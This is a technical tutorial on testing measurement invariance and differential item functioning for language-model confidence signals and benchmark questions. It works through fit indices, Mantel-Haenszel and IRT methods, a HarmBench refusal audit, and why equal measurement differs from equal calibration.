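A tester can also set the scale by fixing one signal's loading at 1 in every group, instead of fixing the variance of θ. This makes that signal the anchor. The probe is a bad choice of anchor because, if its loading has halved in law, fixing it at 1 will make the other three loadings appear to have doubled.

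Comparisons between two prompts or two model versions usually use the same questions, so the cases come in pairs and the method for repeated measurements suits them better. This method treats the two sets of answers like two waves of a survey of the same people. The tester can let each signal's residual correlate between the waves, because a question whose odd wording misleads the probe under one prompt will probably mislead it under the other.

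### Judging the loss of fit

The traditional measure is χ², which grows with the number of cases as well as with the distance between the observed figures and those the factor model implies. If three added constraints are very slightly wrong, they might raise χ² by about 7 with 500 cases, just below the 7.8 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. With 5,000 cases, the same error would raise it by about 43. Cases are easy to generate with a language model, so a tester who relies on χ² will reject invariance over differences that have no practical importance.

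Most researchers therefore look at changes in two other indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) sets the misfit against that of a baseline model in which the signals are unrelated:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df)/(χ²₀ − df₀)

The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of observed figures minus the number of free parameters, and the subscript 0 marks the baseline. The index is 1 for a perfect fit. It stays roughly stable as cases are added because the numerator and denominator grow alike. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom and is 0 for a perfect fit.

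The best-known limits come from a 2007 study by Fang Fang Chen: an added set of constraints should not lower CFI by more than 0.01 or raise RMSEA by more than 0.015. The choice of measure can change the result. Bratt used European Social Survey data from 546,954 respondents in 39 countries. In the comparison between countries, the χ² test rejected both metric and scalar invariance, whereas Chen's limits gave some support to metric invariance and none to scalar invariance.

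These limits are conventions, and researchers disagree on them. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), which compares many countries, accepts a change of 0.02 in CFI and 0.03 in RMSEA at the metric step and keeps Chen's limits for the scalar step. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, Meade, Johnson and Braddy simulated data that violated invariance and found that a far stricter limit of 0.002 on the change in CFI seemed to work well. A fall of 0.005, which is acceptable under Chen's limit, would exceed theirs.

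*Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* argues that no single limit can work everywhere, because the range of changes to expect depends on the model and the data. It offers software that derives limits from simulated data resembling the researcher's own. Simulated limits suit confidence signals better than fixed ones, because four machine-generated scores have little in common with the long questionnaires on which the usual limits are based. A tester who uses fixed limits should choose them before seeing the results.

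Hayduk (2016) complains in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments* that researchers often test the configural model inadequately before adding constraints. This matters because the later steps measure only how much worse the fit becomes. If one latent variable explained the signals poorly to begin with, constraining the loadings to be equal may worsen the fit only slightly, and the tester may report metric invariance for a quantity that the signals do not share.

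### When only some parameters differ

When full invariance fails, testers usually free individual parameters. The software estimates how much lifting each constraint would improve the fit, and the tester lifts those that would improve it most. Leitgöb and colleagues report a common rule that two indicators with equal loadings and intercepts in all groups are enough for comparison. A few studies found such partial invariance insufficient, but a later set of simulations found it adequate under various conditions.

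Partial invariance can be more useful to a developer than full invariance. If three signals behave the same in history and medicine and only the probe's intercept differs, the factor model estimates the size of the shift, such as 0.6, and the developer could subtract it from the probe's medical scores.

However, that estimate depends on which signals the tester trusts. Suppose that all loadings are 1, and that two signals have averages 0.6 higher in medicine than in history while the other two have the same averages in both. The model may be equally good at both subjects, with the first two intercepts 0.6 higher in medicine. It may instead be better at medicine by 0.6, with the other two intercepts 0.6 lower. Both explanations require freeing two intercepts, and they fit equally well. The true difference in θ could also be 0.3, with the first two intercepts 0.3 higher and the other two 0.3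 lower. More cases won't show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same averages.

Methods for approximate invariance deal with this by making an assumption about the pattern of differences between groups. The Bayesian version assumes many small differences. For example, if the prior distribution for the difference between two groups' loadings has mean 0 and variance 0.01, differences beyond about 0.2 are unlikely, and the prior pulls the estimates towards equality. The alignment method starts from the configural model and, while keeping its fit, looks for the means and variances of θ that leave most parameters nearly equal and a few very different. Its developers first suggested that comparisons would usually be valid if no more than 20 per cent of the parameters differed, and later allowed more. Both methods were designed for many groups, so they would suit a comparison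 of 40 languages better than one of two prompts.

In the example, the Bayesian assumption favours a difference of 0.3, and alignment favours 0 or 0.6. Choosing among these values requires outside information, such as graded answers or a reason to think that the change doesn't affect a particular signal.

### Signals that break the assumptions

A developer who has only one probe would not solve the problem of finding four indicators by training three more on neighbouring layers. The factor model assumes that the residuals of different signals are unrelated, but neighbouring layers contain much of the same information. If formal wording causes an error in the probe at layer 25, it will probably cause a similar error in those at layers 24 and 26. The shared error then counts as part of θ, and four probes that are all wrong about law can pass every step. Agreement among samples and semantic entropy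 have the same weakness when the tester computes both from the same set of answers. The tester can let the residuals of such signals correlate, or average the signals into one indicator and find others that work differently.

Bounded scores can also make a signal fail the metric test when its meaning is the same in every subject. The factor model is linear, but confidence can't go above 1. Suppose a signal follows the logistic curve σ(θ) in every subject. The curve's slope is about 0.25 near θ = 0 but only about 0.045 near θ = 3. If history is hard for the language model (θ near 0) and arithmetic is easy (θ near 3), a straight line fitted to each subject will have a much smaller loading in arithmetic, and the signal will fail the test. *Non-invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023) identifies this effect of bounded scales as a main source of apparent non-invariance in international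 surveys.

For a probe, the tester can easily fix this by using the raw score w·h + b, which has no limits. For probabilities, the tester can convert them to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On that scale, a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 is a step of 0.20, while one from 0.90 to 0.95 is a step of 0.75.

Verbalised confidence needs another approach because language models tend to give only a few round numbers. Factor models for ordered categories assume a continuous value behind each answer and estimate the thresholds at which the answer changes from, say, 80 to 90 per cent. The tester then checks for equal thresholds instead of equal intercepts. With weighted least squares, a common estimation method, the tester goes straight from the configural model to the scalar one because, according to the Mplus guide, the metric model can't be identified for yes/no or ordinal signals. The usual cutoffs for CFI and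 RMSEA are also less reliable, because they come from continuous data and, according to *Fit Index Criteria for Multisample SEM with Ordinal Data*, often don't work well with ordinal indicators.

The most serious bias that these tests miss is one that raises every signal in proportion to its loading. It has the same effect as a higher θ, so the scalar model fits perfectly. Bratt found a case of this kind in real data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in one round of the European Social Survey replaced interviews with self-completed questionnaires. Reported trust fell sharply in those countries and recovered in the next round, probably because people give more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer. The scores in that round were not comparable across countries, but the alignment method did not detect the problem. It flagged 6.9 per cent of the parameters for social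 trust as different, compared with 7.6 per cent in the round before and 11.4 per cent in the round after.

A new prompt could easily affect a language model the way the missing interviewer affected the survey. For instance, an instruction to sound authoritative might raise stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement together. The tester has to grade some answers to detect this.

### Whether comparison requires full invariance

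Social scientists disagree about how much a failed test should matter. Leitgöb and colleagues write that invariance "simply guarantees that the measures at hand can be compared", and that without it an apparent difference between groups may be an artefact of the method. Sühr and colleagues also consider it necessary for valid comparisons between populations. But critics argue that a set of questions can pass and still measure different things, as Bratt's survey example shows, or fail and still support useful comparisons.

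Welzel and colleagues argue that failing these tests often doesn't matter. They think researchers should judge a measure by whether it relates to other variables as theory predicts, and that most errors in individual answers cancel out in national averages. In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply that factor models for ordered categories can handle bounded scales, and that checking a measure against other variables assumes it is comparable across countries. In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) respond with a mathematical proof that differences in group averages on bounded scales produce non-invariance.

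Others object to how researchers use the tests. Bratt cites Robitzsch and Lüdtke, who accept that invariance tests help researchers understand data but say the tests cannot replace evidence about what the questions measure. He also cites Funder and Gardiner, who worry that strict requirements penalise researchers who collect data in more than one country.

Bratt tested part of the dispute by comparing simple averages of the survey answers with scores from the alignment method, which adjusts for differences in loadings and intercepts. Across countries, the two correlated at 0.983 or above in every round, so the adjustment made little difference. But for political trust over time within a single country, the correlation was only 0.904 in the United Kingdom and 0.786 in Belgium. The simple averages also had confidence intervals that were too narrow. Bratt recommends them only for describing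 groups, not for analysing individuals.

The argument from averages is therefore of little help for monitoring. A developer who wants to know whether a model is generally more confident in French than in Finnish might get by without scalar invariance, but a monitor applies its threshold to one answer at a time, so a shift of 0.6 in the probe's intercept does not cancel out.

The critics' case for external checks is stronger, though, for language models than for surveys. Meuleman and colleagues' objection is a strong one for surveys because the other variables are usually questionnaire answers too, with the same doubts about comparability. The correctness of a model's answer can often be checked against a key that does not depend on any confidence signal. Where graded answers are available in both groups, they are better evidence than a good CFI. The factor tests are most useful where grading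 is expensive, and for finding out which signal has changed and whether the change is in its slope or its intercept.

### The tests on language models so far

Researchers have mostly applied these methods to language models that fill in questionnaires written for people. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) ran the full sequence on simulated answers from men and women. CFI was 0.954 for the configural model, 0.953 with equal loadings, 0.932 with equal intercepts and 0.931 with equal residual variances. Equal loadings lower CFI by only 0.001, well within Chen's limit, but equal intercepts lower it by another 0.021, about twice the limit. The paper calls the evidence for scalar invariance limited. The small drop with equal residual variances is not reassuring, because it is measured against a model that had already failed.

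In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 language models answer as Lithuanian employees and compared their answers with those of 263 real employees. They used parts of the method as an approximation, including the change in CFI and Tucker's φ, which measures how similar two sets of loadings are. On a work engagement questionnaire, ten of the 37 models had a φ no higher than would be expected if the questions were shuffled.

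Comparing with shuffled questions would also be a sensible precaution for confidence signals, because φ tends to be high when all the loadings are positive. For example, if the loadings are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in one group and the same numbers in reverse order in another, φ is 0.94, even though the strongest signal in one group is the weakest in the other.

Some questionnaires fail at the configural level. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites a study in which models' answers to personality tests did not form the intended traits, but grouped mainly by whether agreeing raised or lowered the score. In other work it cites, models agreed both that they were introverts and that they were extroverts. The same tendency to agree could distort P(True).

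Lin asks for at least scalar invariance, or equal thresholds for ordinal answers, before researchers compare the scores of people and language models. Lin adds that comparisons between models, versions or sets of prompts may need it too. Ghosh and colleagues point out that most benchmarks of verbalised confidence use a single prompt template, and so rely on invariance across wordings without testing it.

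Research on models' internals sometimes uses "invariance" in a looser sense. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M2 — Invariance*, part of a set of standards for such research, requires that a classifier trained on one model do better than chance on another, and that a metric not differ significantly between prompt templates. A classifier can meet the first requirement even if the slope and intercept change a lot between models. Comparing templates can't distinguish a change in the instrument from a real change in what it measures, and a metric will almost always pass if the sample is small enough.

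No published study appears to have run the full sequence on a confidence probe. Existing studies instead apply a frozen probe to new questions and report its AUROC or calibration, and these measures correspond only loosely to the levels above. A lower AUROC can result from a smaller loading, more noise, or a narrower range of θ in the new group. If the AUROC stays the same but the average score moves away from the share of right answers, possible causes include a shifted intercept and a bias common to all signals. Results from a single probe can't distinguish between these two.

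## Checking questions and question types for differential item functioning

A developer who has only one probe can still check it for a shifted intercept or slope by grading some answers. The developer compares the probe's scores for cases from two groups, using cases that the model is equally likely to get right. Psychometricians developed this kind of comparison, called differential item functioning (DIF) analysis, to check exam questions one at a time. In *A DIF Primer*, a guide for the American testing organisation ETS, Zieky (2003) writes that DIF occurs when people in different groups have about the same knowledge and skill but perform very differently on a question.

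With language models, DIF analysis can check both benchmark questions and confidence signals. A question can be harder for one group of models than for another group of equal ability, perhaps because one developer's training data contained the answer. A confidence signal can also reach the threshold for releasing an answer more often in one group of cases than in another where the model has the same true chance of success.

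| | DIF in a question | DIF in a signal |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester checks | Whether models answer the question correctly | Whether the signal fires |
| Units | Language models | Cases |
| Typical groups | Model families, or language versions of the question | Subjects, languages, prompts or model versions |
| Matching variable | The model's ability | The model's chance of success on the question |

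If a model is right more often in history than in law, a good probe should fire more often in history, so a difference in averages is not in itself DIF. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, call this overall difference *impact* and stress that a DIF analysis must "compare the comparable".

### Matching, anchors and purification

Testing organisations usually match people on their total score. Zieky acknowledges that this looks circular, because it uses a test that may contain unfair questions to find the unfair ones. ETS reduces the problem through purification. Analysts run a preliminary DIF analysis, remove the questions with high DIF values from the total, and match people again on the new score. The remaining questions serve as anchors. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that purification improves detection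 when most of the DIF favours the same group, but can reduce it when the DIF is balanced between groups. Zwick recommends purification when the pattern is unknown.

The total score may also measure the wrong ability. In Zieky's example, a mathematics test has many algebra questions and few geometry questions, so people with equal totals are matched mainly on algebra. The geometry questions may then show DIF even though nothing is wrong with them.

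To check a confidence signal, the tester can match cases on the model's success rate, for instance by sampling ten answers to each question and grading them. This removes the circularity because the answer key does not depend on any signal, but errors in the key for one subject would make the model look less reliable there than it is. If the signal is agreement among samples, the tester should calculate it from a separate set of answers. Otherwise a lucky run of right answers will raise both the agreement and the success rate.

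Where grading is too expensive, the other signals can serve as anchors. The tester matches cases on the average of those signals, drops any signal that itself shows DIF, and repeats the comparison. With only four signals, this purification soon leaves too few to match on. Like the factor model, this method misses a bias common to all four.

An exam question that shows DIF can still be fair. Zieky notes that women taking a licensing test for nurses may find a question about breast cancer easier than equally able men do, but the question is fair if all nurses ought to know the answer. A confidence signal's only purpose is to track the chance of being right, so it is faulty if it fires at different rates on cases with the same chance of success, whatever the cause.

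### Logistic regression

The logistic regression for a signal is

logit P(fires) = β0 + β1m + β2g + β3mg

where logit means the log-odds, m is the matching variable, and g is 0 for cases in the first group and 1 for cases in the second. β1 is how steeply firing increases with the success rate. If β2 differs from 0 and β3 does not, the log-odds differ between the groups by the same amount at every success rate, which is uniform DIF. If β3 differs from 0, the gap changes with the success rate, which is non-uniform DIF.

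*LRDIF_ES* (Fu and Monfils, 2016) tests for uniform and non-uniform DIF by fitting three models: one with m alone, one that adds g, and one that also adds mg. If an added term has no effect, twice the gain in log-likelihood follows a χ² distribution, so a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. In the simulations in *Three Statistical Testing Procedures in Logistic Regression* (Paek, 2009), this likelihood-ratio test consistently outperformed the Wald test, which divides an estimate by its standard error. Testing for uniform and non-uniform DIF separately also worked better than testing for both at once.

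These coefficients correspond roughly to the intercept and loading of the factor model. Raising a signal's intercept makes it fire more often at every success rate, which changes β2, and changing its loading changes β3. But extra noise in one group also flattens the relation between success and firing, so a nonzero β3 does not prove that the loading has changed. When β3 is not 0, β2 gives only the gap at m = 0, so the tester should set m = 0 at a useful success rate, such as 50 per cent.

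### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

An older method, Mantel-Haenszel, sorts cases into bands by the matching variable and compares the groups within each band. In this invented example, each band has 100 history cases and 100 law cases.

| Success rate | History: fires | History: doesn't fire | Law: fires | Law: doesn't fire | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 2.25 |
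| Middle | 50 | 50 | 33 | 67 | 2.03 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 67 | 33 | 1.97 |

If A, B, C and D are the four counts in a row, from left to right, and N is their total, the common odds ratio is

α = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N)

The numerator is 1,800/200 + 3,350/200 + 2,640/200 = 38.95. The denominator is 800/200 + 1,650/200 + 1,340/200 = 18.95. Their ratio is 2.06, so at the same success rate the odds that the signal fires are about twice as high in history as in law.

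ETS converts the odds ratio to its own scale of question difficulty by calculating −2.35 ln α, which here is −2.35 × 0.720 = −1.69. A negative value means that the question is harder for the second group or, in this case, that the signal fires less readily there. The standard error comes from the usual variance formula for ln α:

Var(ln α) = ΣPR / 2(ΣR)² + Σ(PS + QR) / (2 ΣR ΣS) + ΣQS / 2(ΣS)²

with R = AD/N, S = BC/N, P = (A + D)/N and Q = (B + C)/N. The terms are 0.0073, 0.0187 and 0.0113, which add up to 0.0373. The square root is 0.193, and multiplying by 2.35 gives a standard error of 0.45 on the ETS scale.

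ETS sorts questions into three classes. Zieky gives the rules:

| Class | Rule for the ETS statistic, ignoring its sign |
|---|---|
| A | Below 1.0, or not significantly different from 0 |
| B | Everything that is neither A nor C |
| C | At least 1.5, and significantly greater than 1.0 |

Values of 1.0 and 1.5 correspond to odds ratios of about 1.53 and 1.89. The example isn't in class A, because 1.69 is more than three standard errors from 0. It is above 1.5, but it exceeds 1.0 by only 0.69/0.45 = 1.5 standard errors, and a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level requires 1.645, so the signal is in class B. With twice as many cases and the same proportions, the standard error would fall to 0.32 and the excess would be 2.2 standard errors, which would put the signal in class C.

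ETS test assemblers may use class C questions only when the test specifications require them and the DIF does not appear to reflect bias. Zwick found that the class C rule often misses DIF even in large samples.

Fu and Monfils use another rule, which classifies DIF by how much the group terms add to Nagelkerke's R², a measure of how well a logistic regression predicts the outcome. A significant gain of at least 0.035 is class B, and one of at least 0.070 is class C. In the example, adding the group raises R² from 0.295 to 0.320. This gain of 0.025 is class A, and would still be class A with more cases in the same proportions. The two rules therefore classify the same signal differently, and with twice the cases the DIF would be negligible under this rule and severe under the other. There is no special reason to use either set of limits for confidence signals. A developer would learn more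 from the firing rates. For every 100 law answers in the middle band, the system withholds 17 that it would have released in history.

The logistic regression, with the bands coded −1, 0 and 1, gives β2 = −0.73 and β3 = 0.06. The standard error of β3 is about 0.26, so there is no sign of non-uniform DIF. We check for it separately because Mantel-Haenszel can miss it. If the signal had fired on 35, 50 and 65 law cases, the numerator and denominator of α would both be 33 and the odds ratio exactly 1, even though the signal would be releasing too many unreliable answers in law and too few reliable ones. In *Applying the Breslow-Day Test of Trend in Odds Ratio Heterogeneity*, Penfield (2003) added a test of whether the odds ratio rises or falls across bands and found that the combination performed well in various simulated conditions.

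### The item response theory version

Item response theory describes each question by a curve. In a common version, a language model of ability θ answers correctly with probability σ(a(θ − b)), where b is the question's difficulty and a determines how steep the curve is. The tester estimates a curve for each group and compares the two. Zumbo (2007), in *Three Generations of DIF Analyses*, explains that uniform DIF moves one curve sideways, while non-uniform DIF changes its steepness, so the curves may cross. The area between the curves measures the size of the DIF. The same method applies to a confidence signal, with cases in place of language models and the signal firing in place of a correct answer.

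The question difficulties for the two groups must be on the same scale before the tester compares them. Software often sets the average ability to 0, and if it does so separately in each group, a group whose true average is lower by 1 will appear to find every question harder by 1. To correct this, the tester can take the average difference in difficulty on the anchor questions as the difference in ability, and subtract it from the difference on every question. Zumbo criticises several studies that skipped this step and compared the raw difficulties.

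Faulty anchors distort the results for sound questions. Suppose two groups are equally able, but four of ten questions are harder by 1 for the second group. If all ten serve as anchors, the average difference of 0.4 is subtracted from each question's difference, so the faulty questions appear harder by only 0.6 and the six sound ones appear easier by 0.4. Purification would remove the four questions with the largest differences from the anchors and bring the sound ones back to 0. But if six of the ten were faulty, they would appear harder by 0.4 and the four sound questions easier by 0.6, so purification would remove the sound ones.

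Language model benchmarks also tend to have too few test takers for this method. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites Jiang and colleagues' warning that 30 models are too few to estimate question parameters well. They recommend generating artificial responses from the fitted model to see whether the analysis recovers the known parameters. The same caution applies to high reported DIF rates. For example, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* flagged 48.3 per cent of questions in the multilingual arithmetic benchmark MGSM relative to English. By contrast, a study of confidence signals can easily produce thousands of cases, but has only a few signals from which to estimate θ.

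### Imperfect matching and false alarms

Ten graded answers give only a rough estimate of a success rate, and the error can look like DIF. Suppose the model has either an 80 per cent or a 50 per cent chance of getting each question right, and four fifths of history questions but only one fifth of law questions are of the easier kind. If a tester compares questions that the model got right seven times out of ten, the true success rate will average 76 per cent for the history questions and 59 per cent for the law questions. The rates differ because seven out of ten is more often a lucky result in law, where most questions are hard. A sound signal would fire more often on the history questions, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it had DIF.

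More samples largely solve the problem. With 70 right answers out of 100, the true averages would be 80.0 and 79.5 per cent. Short exams have the same problem. Paek thinks matching on total scores probably did little harm in his simulations, where the test had 41 questions and the groups differed by half a standard deviation. A success rate from ten samples is more like a score on a ten-question test. Wide bands make the matching worse, since the groups can differ within a band. Logistic regression doesn't need bands, but it is still affected by error in the success rates.

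Testing many questions or signals also produces false flags. A developer who checks four signals in 30 subjects runs 120 tests, and at the 5 per cent level should expect six flags even if there is no DIF. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the testing organisation ACT, warns that when an analysis flags only about 5 per cent of questions, many of the flags could be false. Raising the threshold for flagging removes some false flags but misses more real DIF.

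### The HarmBench audit

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested HarmBench, a set of prompts requesting harmful or copyrighted material from models. They used results for 81 models on 398 prompts from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Two of the 81 models also judged the responses, and a model passed a prompt only if both judges gave it a perfect score. They mainly compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models.

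The researchers estimated each model's overall tendency to refuse, used it to sort the models into three bands, and calculated a Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio for every prompt. To see how large an odds ratio could arise by chance, they simulated 5,000 datasets in which the developer made no difference and ran the same analysis on each. A prompt's item-level cutoff is the odds ratio it exceeded in 5 per cent of the simulations. The stricter family-wise cutoff is the odds ratio that the most extreme prompt exceeded in 5 per cent of them, so without DIF there is only a 5 per cent chance of flagging any prompt.

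At the item-level cutoffs, 94 prompts showed DIF between the two developers, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Only 13 did at the family-wise cutoff. Closed models passed 78 per cent of prompts and openly available models passed 51 per cent, but no prompt reached the family-wise cutoff in that comparison, which therefore showed large impact without clear DIF.

When Stewart and colleagues matched models separately on direct requests, requests set within a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text, the number of flags fell from 13 to one. In a parallel analysis with logistic regression, it fell from 17 to two. One explanation, as in Zieky's geometry example, is that HarmBench mixes several abilities, and models with equal totals may differ in each. For instance, whether a model reproduces copyrighted text depends mostly on what it has memorised. In support of this explanation,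 a statistical model with three separate abilities predicted held-out responses better than the best single-ability model (log-loss 0.258 against 0.322, where lower is better).

However, the narrower scores come from the same prompts the researchers were testing. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that if one developer's models really are better at refusing one type of request, some of that difference will count toward their ability scores and drop out of the comparison. At the item-level cutoffs, 50 of the 398 prompts still showed DIF, more than the 20 expected by chance. Models from one developer also share training methods, so they are not independent test takers, which may have inflated the original number of flags.

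Splitting by question type would also help a developer whose probe fires less readily in law than in history. If the difference disappears when the developer compares the two subjects on recall questions alone and on reasoning questions alone, it comes from the mix of question types, and setting a threshold for each type would make more sense than setting one for each subject.

### DIF between model families

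Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, examined whether DIF affects which of two models appears better. They used responses from 1,823 to 5,000 models on each of five benchmarks and compared the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. Because one ability score might not be enough, they adjusted for 8 to 128 dimensions of performance, estimated without using the family names, and then measured how much each question still favoured one family over another.

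After three rounds of purification, Zheng and Yang kept the half of the questions with the least DIF, while preserving the balance of topics and difficulty. They selected these questions using models uploaded by half of the accounts, then used them to rank models uploaded by the other half. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random sets of questions with the same size and balance.

Model rankings on the shorter versions stayed similar to those on the full benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.900 to 0.948. But many pairs of models from different families changed places when their scores had been within one percentage point of each other.

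| Benchmark | Reversals with low-DIF questions | Reversals with random questions (median) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

WinoGrande showed no effect beyond that of shortening the test. On the other four benchmarks, close pairs within the same family also changed places about 10 percentage points more often than with random questions, so differences between families don't explain all of the effect. The size of the effect also depends on how the analysis adjusts for ability. A different method reduced the excess reversals from 16.9–28.6 points to 7.5–23.1.

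No family benefited consistently across benchmarks, so these results don't support a general correction in favour of any one family, such as Llama. But the DIF was partly reproducible. When Zheng and Yang estimated it separately in the two halves of the accounts, between 31.5 and 38.5 per cent of the questions in the top fifth for DIF in one half were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. Two language models labelled the questions' content, but no category reliably distinguished the questions with high DIF.

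Answer format may explain some DIF. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two variants of Mistral 7B whose totals on BIG-Bench Hard differed by only 17 correct answers out of 5,761. On a task about humorous changes to names, one variant did about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C. A DIF analysis could flag many of these questions even if the models understood them equally well. Across four benchmarks, questions grouped more strongly by correct answer when the evaluators scored the option's letter than when they scored its text. Testers should check whether the correct letters are distributed the same way in both groups before they attribute DIF to the subject matter.

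## Why equal measurement and equal calibration are different requirements

A DIF analysis compares scores among cases where the model has the same chance of success. A developer who relies on a threshold usually needs the reverse comparison: among answers with the same score, is the model right equally often in history and in law? If so, the signal has predictive invariance:

P(right | s, g) = P(right | s)

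Here s is the score and g the group. A signal that is calibrated in every group has this property.

A confidence signal generally can't have both measurement invariance and predictive invariance if the model is more accurate in one group than in another. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) write in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* that psychologists long treated the two properties as much the same thing, and that some still cite one as evidence for the other.

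### Identical measurement with different calibration

Suppose that in both history and law, a probe's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong answers, and a standard deviation of 1 for each. The probe then responds to correctness identically in the two subjects, and its AUROC is 0.92 in each. The subjects differ only in the model's accuracy, which is 80 per cent in history and 30 per cent in law.

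By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an answer with score s is right are the overall odds of a right answer multiplied by the ratio of the two densities at s. For these distributions the ratio is e^(2s), so

logit P(right | s, g) = 2s + logit(accuracy in g)

The logit of 0.8 is 1.39 and the logit of 0.3 is −0.85. The two subjects therefore have the same slope, but their intercepts differ by 2.23.

| Score | Chance of being right in history | Chance of being right in law |
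|---|---|---|
| −1 | 35% | 5% |
| 0 | 80% | 30% |
| 1 | 97% | 76% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 96% |

If the system releases every answer that scores above 0, it releases 84 per cent of right answers and 16 per cent of wrong ones in both subjects. But 95.5 per cent of the released answers are right in history and only 69.4 per cent in law, because the model gets many more answers wrong in law. A developer seeing those two figures might well wrongly conclude that the probe had stopped working in law.

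The developer could instead set a separate threshold for each subject, so that both thresholds imply the same chance of being right. A score of 0 implies an 80 per cent chance in history, and a score of about 1.12 implies the same in law. With these thresholds, the system releases 84 per cent of the right answers in history but only 45 per cent of those in law.

### The general results

The psychometrician Roger Millsap worked out the conflict for the factor model in the 1990s. *A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors* (Olivera Aguilar, 2010), a thesis he supervised, summarises his results. Researchers fit a regression line in each group to predict an outcome, such as job performance, from a test score. If the test and the outcome are both measured invariantly and depend on one latent variable, the lines have equal slopes only when that variable has the same variance in both groups.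 Millsap's *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) covers the case where the slopes are equal. The group with the higher latent mean then also has the higher intercept, so its members do better on the outcome than members of the other group with the same score.

The reason is that a high score is partly luck. Kelley's formula, from the 1920s, gives the best estimate of the latent value. For a signal with loading 1 and intercept 0, it is

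E(θ | s, g) = ρs + (1 − ρ) × (mean of θ in g)

where ρ is the reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from θ. The noisier the signal, the more the estimate moves from the score towards the group's average. With a reliability of 0.8 and group averages of 0 and 1, two cases with the same score have expected latent values 0.2 apart. With a reliability of 0.5 (and the same averages) the gap is 0.5, and with a perfectly reliable signal it disappears. Sočan treats this as a special case of predictive invariance in which the test score predicts the latent variable itself.

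Borsboom and colleagues studied what happens when an institution accepts everyone above a cutoff score. They call a person suitable if θ is above a cutoff of its own, and they consider four rates:

- Sensitivity is the share of suitable people whom the institution accepts.
- Specificity is the share of unsuitable people whom it rejects.
- Positive predictive value is the share of accepted people who are suitable.
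- Negative predictive value is the share of rejected people who are unsuitable.

If measurement is invariant and θ varies equally in both groups, the group with the higher average θ provably has higher sensitivity and positive predictive value, while the other group has higher specificity and negative predictive value. In simulations with groups one standard deviation apart, sensitivity differed by 5 to 10 percentage points. Positive predictive value differed by as much as 20 points when the test was less reliable.

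Part of their result for groups with unequal variances was wrong. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) reports that the inequalities for specificity and negative predictive value were reversed. It also finds that setting the cutoff for suitability at 0 was not a harmless convention, because the result depends on how far each group's average lies above the cutoff, measured in that group's own standard deviations. If the group that is further above the cutoff by this measure is also more variable, it has higher sensitivity and positive predictive value. If the other group is more variable, that other group has higher specificity and negative predictive value.

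The conflict remains after the correction, and it holds under weaker assumptions. Heesen and Romeijn drop the linear factor model and require only that the chance of acceptance rises with θ. The latent variable does not have to be normal, as long as its distribution has the same shape in both groups and belongs to a broad family that includes the normal, uniform and exponential distributions. This helps with confidence signals, which are often bounded and rarely normal.

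### When right answers differ in difficulty

In the history and law example, sensitivity was 84 per cent in both subjects and only the predictive values differed. Borsboom and colleagues find differences in all four rates because their latent variable is continuous. In one small example, everyone is suitable, but 80 per cent of the weaker group have θ = 1 and 20 per cent have θ = 2, while these proportions are reversed in the stronger group. The test wrongly rejects 16 per cent of people at θ = 1 and 2 per cent at θ = 2, whichever group they belong to. Overall, it rejects 13 per cent of the weaker group and 5 per cent of the stronger group, because more of the weaker group are close to the cutoff. They describe this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup changes when the subgroups are combined.

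This cannot happen with a binary latent variable, because all suitable people are then alike. Heesen and Romeijn point out that the impossibility results in algorithmic fairness, by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova, use a binary latent variable. Those results show, by Bayes' theorem, that if sensitivity and specificity are equal across groups, the predictive values must differ when the base rates do.

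An answer is either right or wrong, but a confidence signal may track the model's chance of answering correctly, which can take any value from 0 to 1. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 30 per cent chance for each hard one. The signal fires on 90 per cent of easy questions and 20 per cent of hard ones, in every subject and whether or not the answer is right. Four fifths of history questions are easy, compared with one fifth of law questions.

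| | History | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 42% |
| Signal fires on right answers | 85% | 50% |
| Signal fires on wrong answers | 45% | 22% |
| Answers are right when the signal fires | 87% | 62% |

At any given chance of success, this signal behaves the same way in both subjects. It still fires less often on right answers in law, because a larger share of them are lucky answers to hard questions.

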